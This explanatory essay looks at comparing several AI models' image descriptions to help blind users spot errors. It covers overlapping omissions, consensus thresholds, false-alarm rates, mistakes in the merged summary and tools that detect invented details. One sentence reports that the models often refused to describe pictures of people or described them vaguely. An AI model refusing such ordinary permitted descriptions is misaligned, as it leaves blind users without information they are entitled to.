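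A different model helps less with omissions. In tests where models had to find every object in a picture, GPT-6.1 missed some objects in all three of its attempts. A single attempt by either of the other models found 18–26% of those missed objects on document pages, but at most 9% in three other sets of pictures. GPT-6.1 was the best of the three at finding objects, so the others were unlikely to find what it missed. If all three models overlook a warning label, the merged display will give the reader no sign of it.

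Whether two mistaken models disagree also depends on the kind of question. They may well click on different places on a screen, because there are many wrong places to choose. When the only possible answers are true and false, two mistaken models must agree. Gorbett and colleagues found that, for written claims judged true or false, a second model exposed only a third to two-fifths of the better model's mistakes. A blind person should therefore learn more from comparing answers to "What number is the dial on?" than to "Is the oven off?"

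Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, worked out how much agreement is enough. Suppose a model answers the same question about many versions of a chart. Let p be the share of right answers and b the share of the most common wrong answer, and suppose that

b ≤ (1 − p)/L,

where L is larger when the errors are more scattered. The most common wrong answer then has a share of at most 1/L, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If L is 2, agreement above 50% is enough. If L is 1, all the errors could be the same, and even unanimous agreement proves nothing.

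They estimated L by redrawing charts in eight styles that left the data unchanged. Among charts whose most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50 for the three older open models they tested, which corresponds to thresholds of 67–75%. Half of these charts would have needed a higher threshold. The 56% for marble would be too low, though the calculation does not strictly apply to a mixture of models. Blind users cannot measure L for their own pictures, so an app could not promise that any particular percentage is safe.

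Redrawing a chart produced more accurate answers than asking repeatedly about the same drawing, and agreement between the redrawn versions was a better indicator of whether the answer was right. A blind user cannot redraw a chart, but the result supports taking new photographs of an object instead of submitting the same photograph again.

### Correct details and easy pictures

Some of the false alarms in Chen and colleagues' study came from participants treating a model's omission as disagreement. The map of American ancestry contained so many numbers that each model mentioned different ones. One participant flagged the figure for Romania, which was correct, because only some models mentioned it.

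Other systems compare several models' descriptions and keep only what they agree on. *Layers of Image Description*, a guide on the AppleVis website for blind users of Apple products, recommends such tools for exploring or learning, not for critical decisions. This approach reduces invented details, but it would remove both the books and the television from the living room description, and it could remove a warning that only one model was able to read. It might be better for the software to ask the other models about the detail they left out, for example whether the map has a figure for Romania.

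The fall in perceived reliability from 5.78 to 3.93 was probably justified for these pictures, which Chen and colleagues chose for their difficulty, but it might not be for ordinary ones. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app's initial descriptions of everyday photographs averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. If the descriptions in Chen and colleagues' study had contained a tenth as many errors and people had raised the same 13 false alarms, only about 9 of 22 alarms (41%) would have been right.

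The screenshot test gives a similar figure. GPT-6.1 clicked in the wrong place on 23 of the 260 screenshots. Its answer differed from Gemini's on 37, and it was wrong on 14 of those, so 38% of the alarms were right. A user who heard many false alarms about ordinary photographs might start to reject good descriptions or ignore the alarms.

Chen and colleagues accept that the display is less useful when descriptions are similar. They suggest that future versions prioritize risky or important differences and let users filter out trivial ones, and they plan to study the display in everyday use. Participants may also reduce the problem by saving the display for pictures that matter. When they could upload their own pictures, the researchers counted 14 of the 18 as serving high-stakes purposes, such as learning a medicine dose or the path of a tornado. The display also had little variation to show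 for pictures of people, because the models often refused to describe them or gave vague descriptions.

### Errors in the merged description

The model that merges the descriptions can make its own mistakes. In another of the study's examples, the summary lists a disagreement over a room's main piece of furniture, which Claude described as a bed and Gemini as an armchair or couch. GPT also described an armchair, but the summary includes that only under unique mentions. Someone who listened to the disagreements would think the models were evenly split, when two of the three had described an armchair. The same summary lists the room's traditional atmosphere as an agreement but its traditional style as something only Claude noted.

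The summary may also hide some differences, because its instructions require the model to give one common version of each agreed claim, such as "the shirt is blue", and leave out variants such as "possibly cyan". This makes the summary shorter, but someone choosing clothes might want to know that the shirt could be cyan.

A blind user can check for errors in merging, unlike errors in reading the image, because the nine original descriptions are text. Few people would want to do this routinely, since 13 of 15 participants found the full list too much to process. But someone who needs a single fact, such as the dose on a label, could search the originals for it. An app could make this easier by linking each merged claim to the sentences it came from.

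Developers could instead use software to identify which claims are wrong, so that users would not have to interpret disagreements. A single general-purpose model does this poorly. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an F1 of 12% at marking the invented parts of long captions.

A group of specially trained models does better. The system described in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), in which several models vote on which parts of an answer have no basis in the picture, came first in three of the four languages in a competition. The models tended to disagree where human annotators disagreed, so some splits may reflect real ambiguity in the picture. An app that settled every split by majority vote would hide that ambiguity from someone checking whether their outfit matched.

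Showing the disagreement also helps users decide what to check. One participant heard one model describe a medicine bottle as square and another describe it as round. He said he could find out which was right by holding the bottle, and would then put less trust in the model that got the shape wrong. That is reasonable up to a point, but a model that gets the shape right can still misread the dose.
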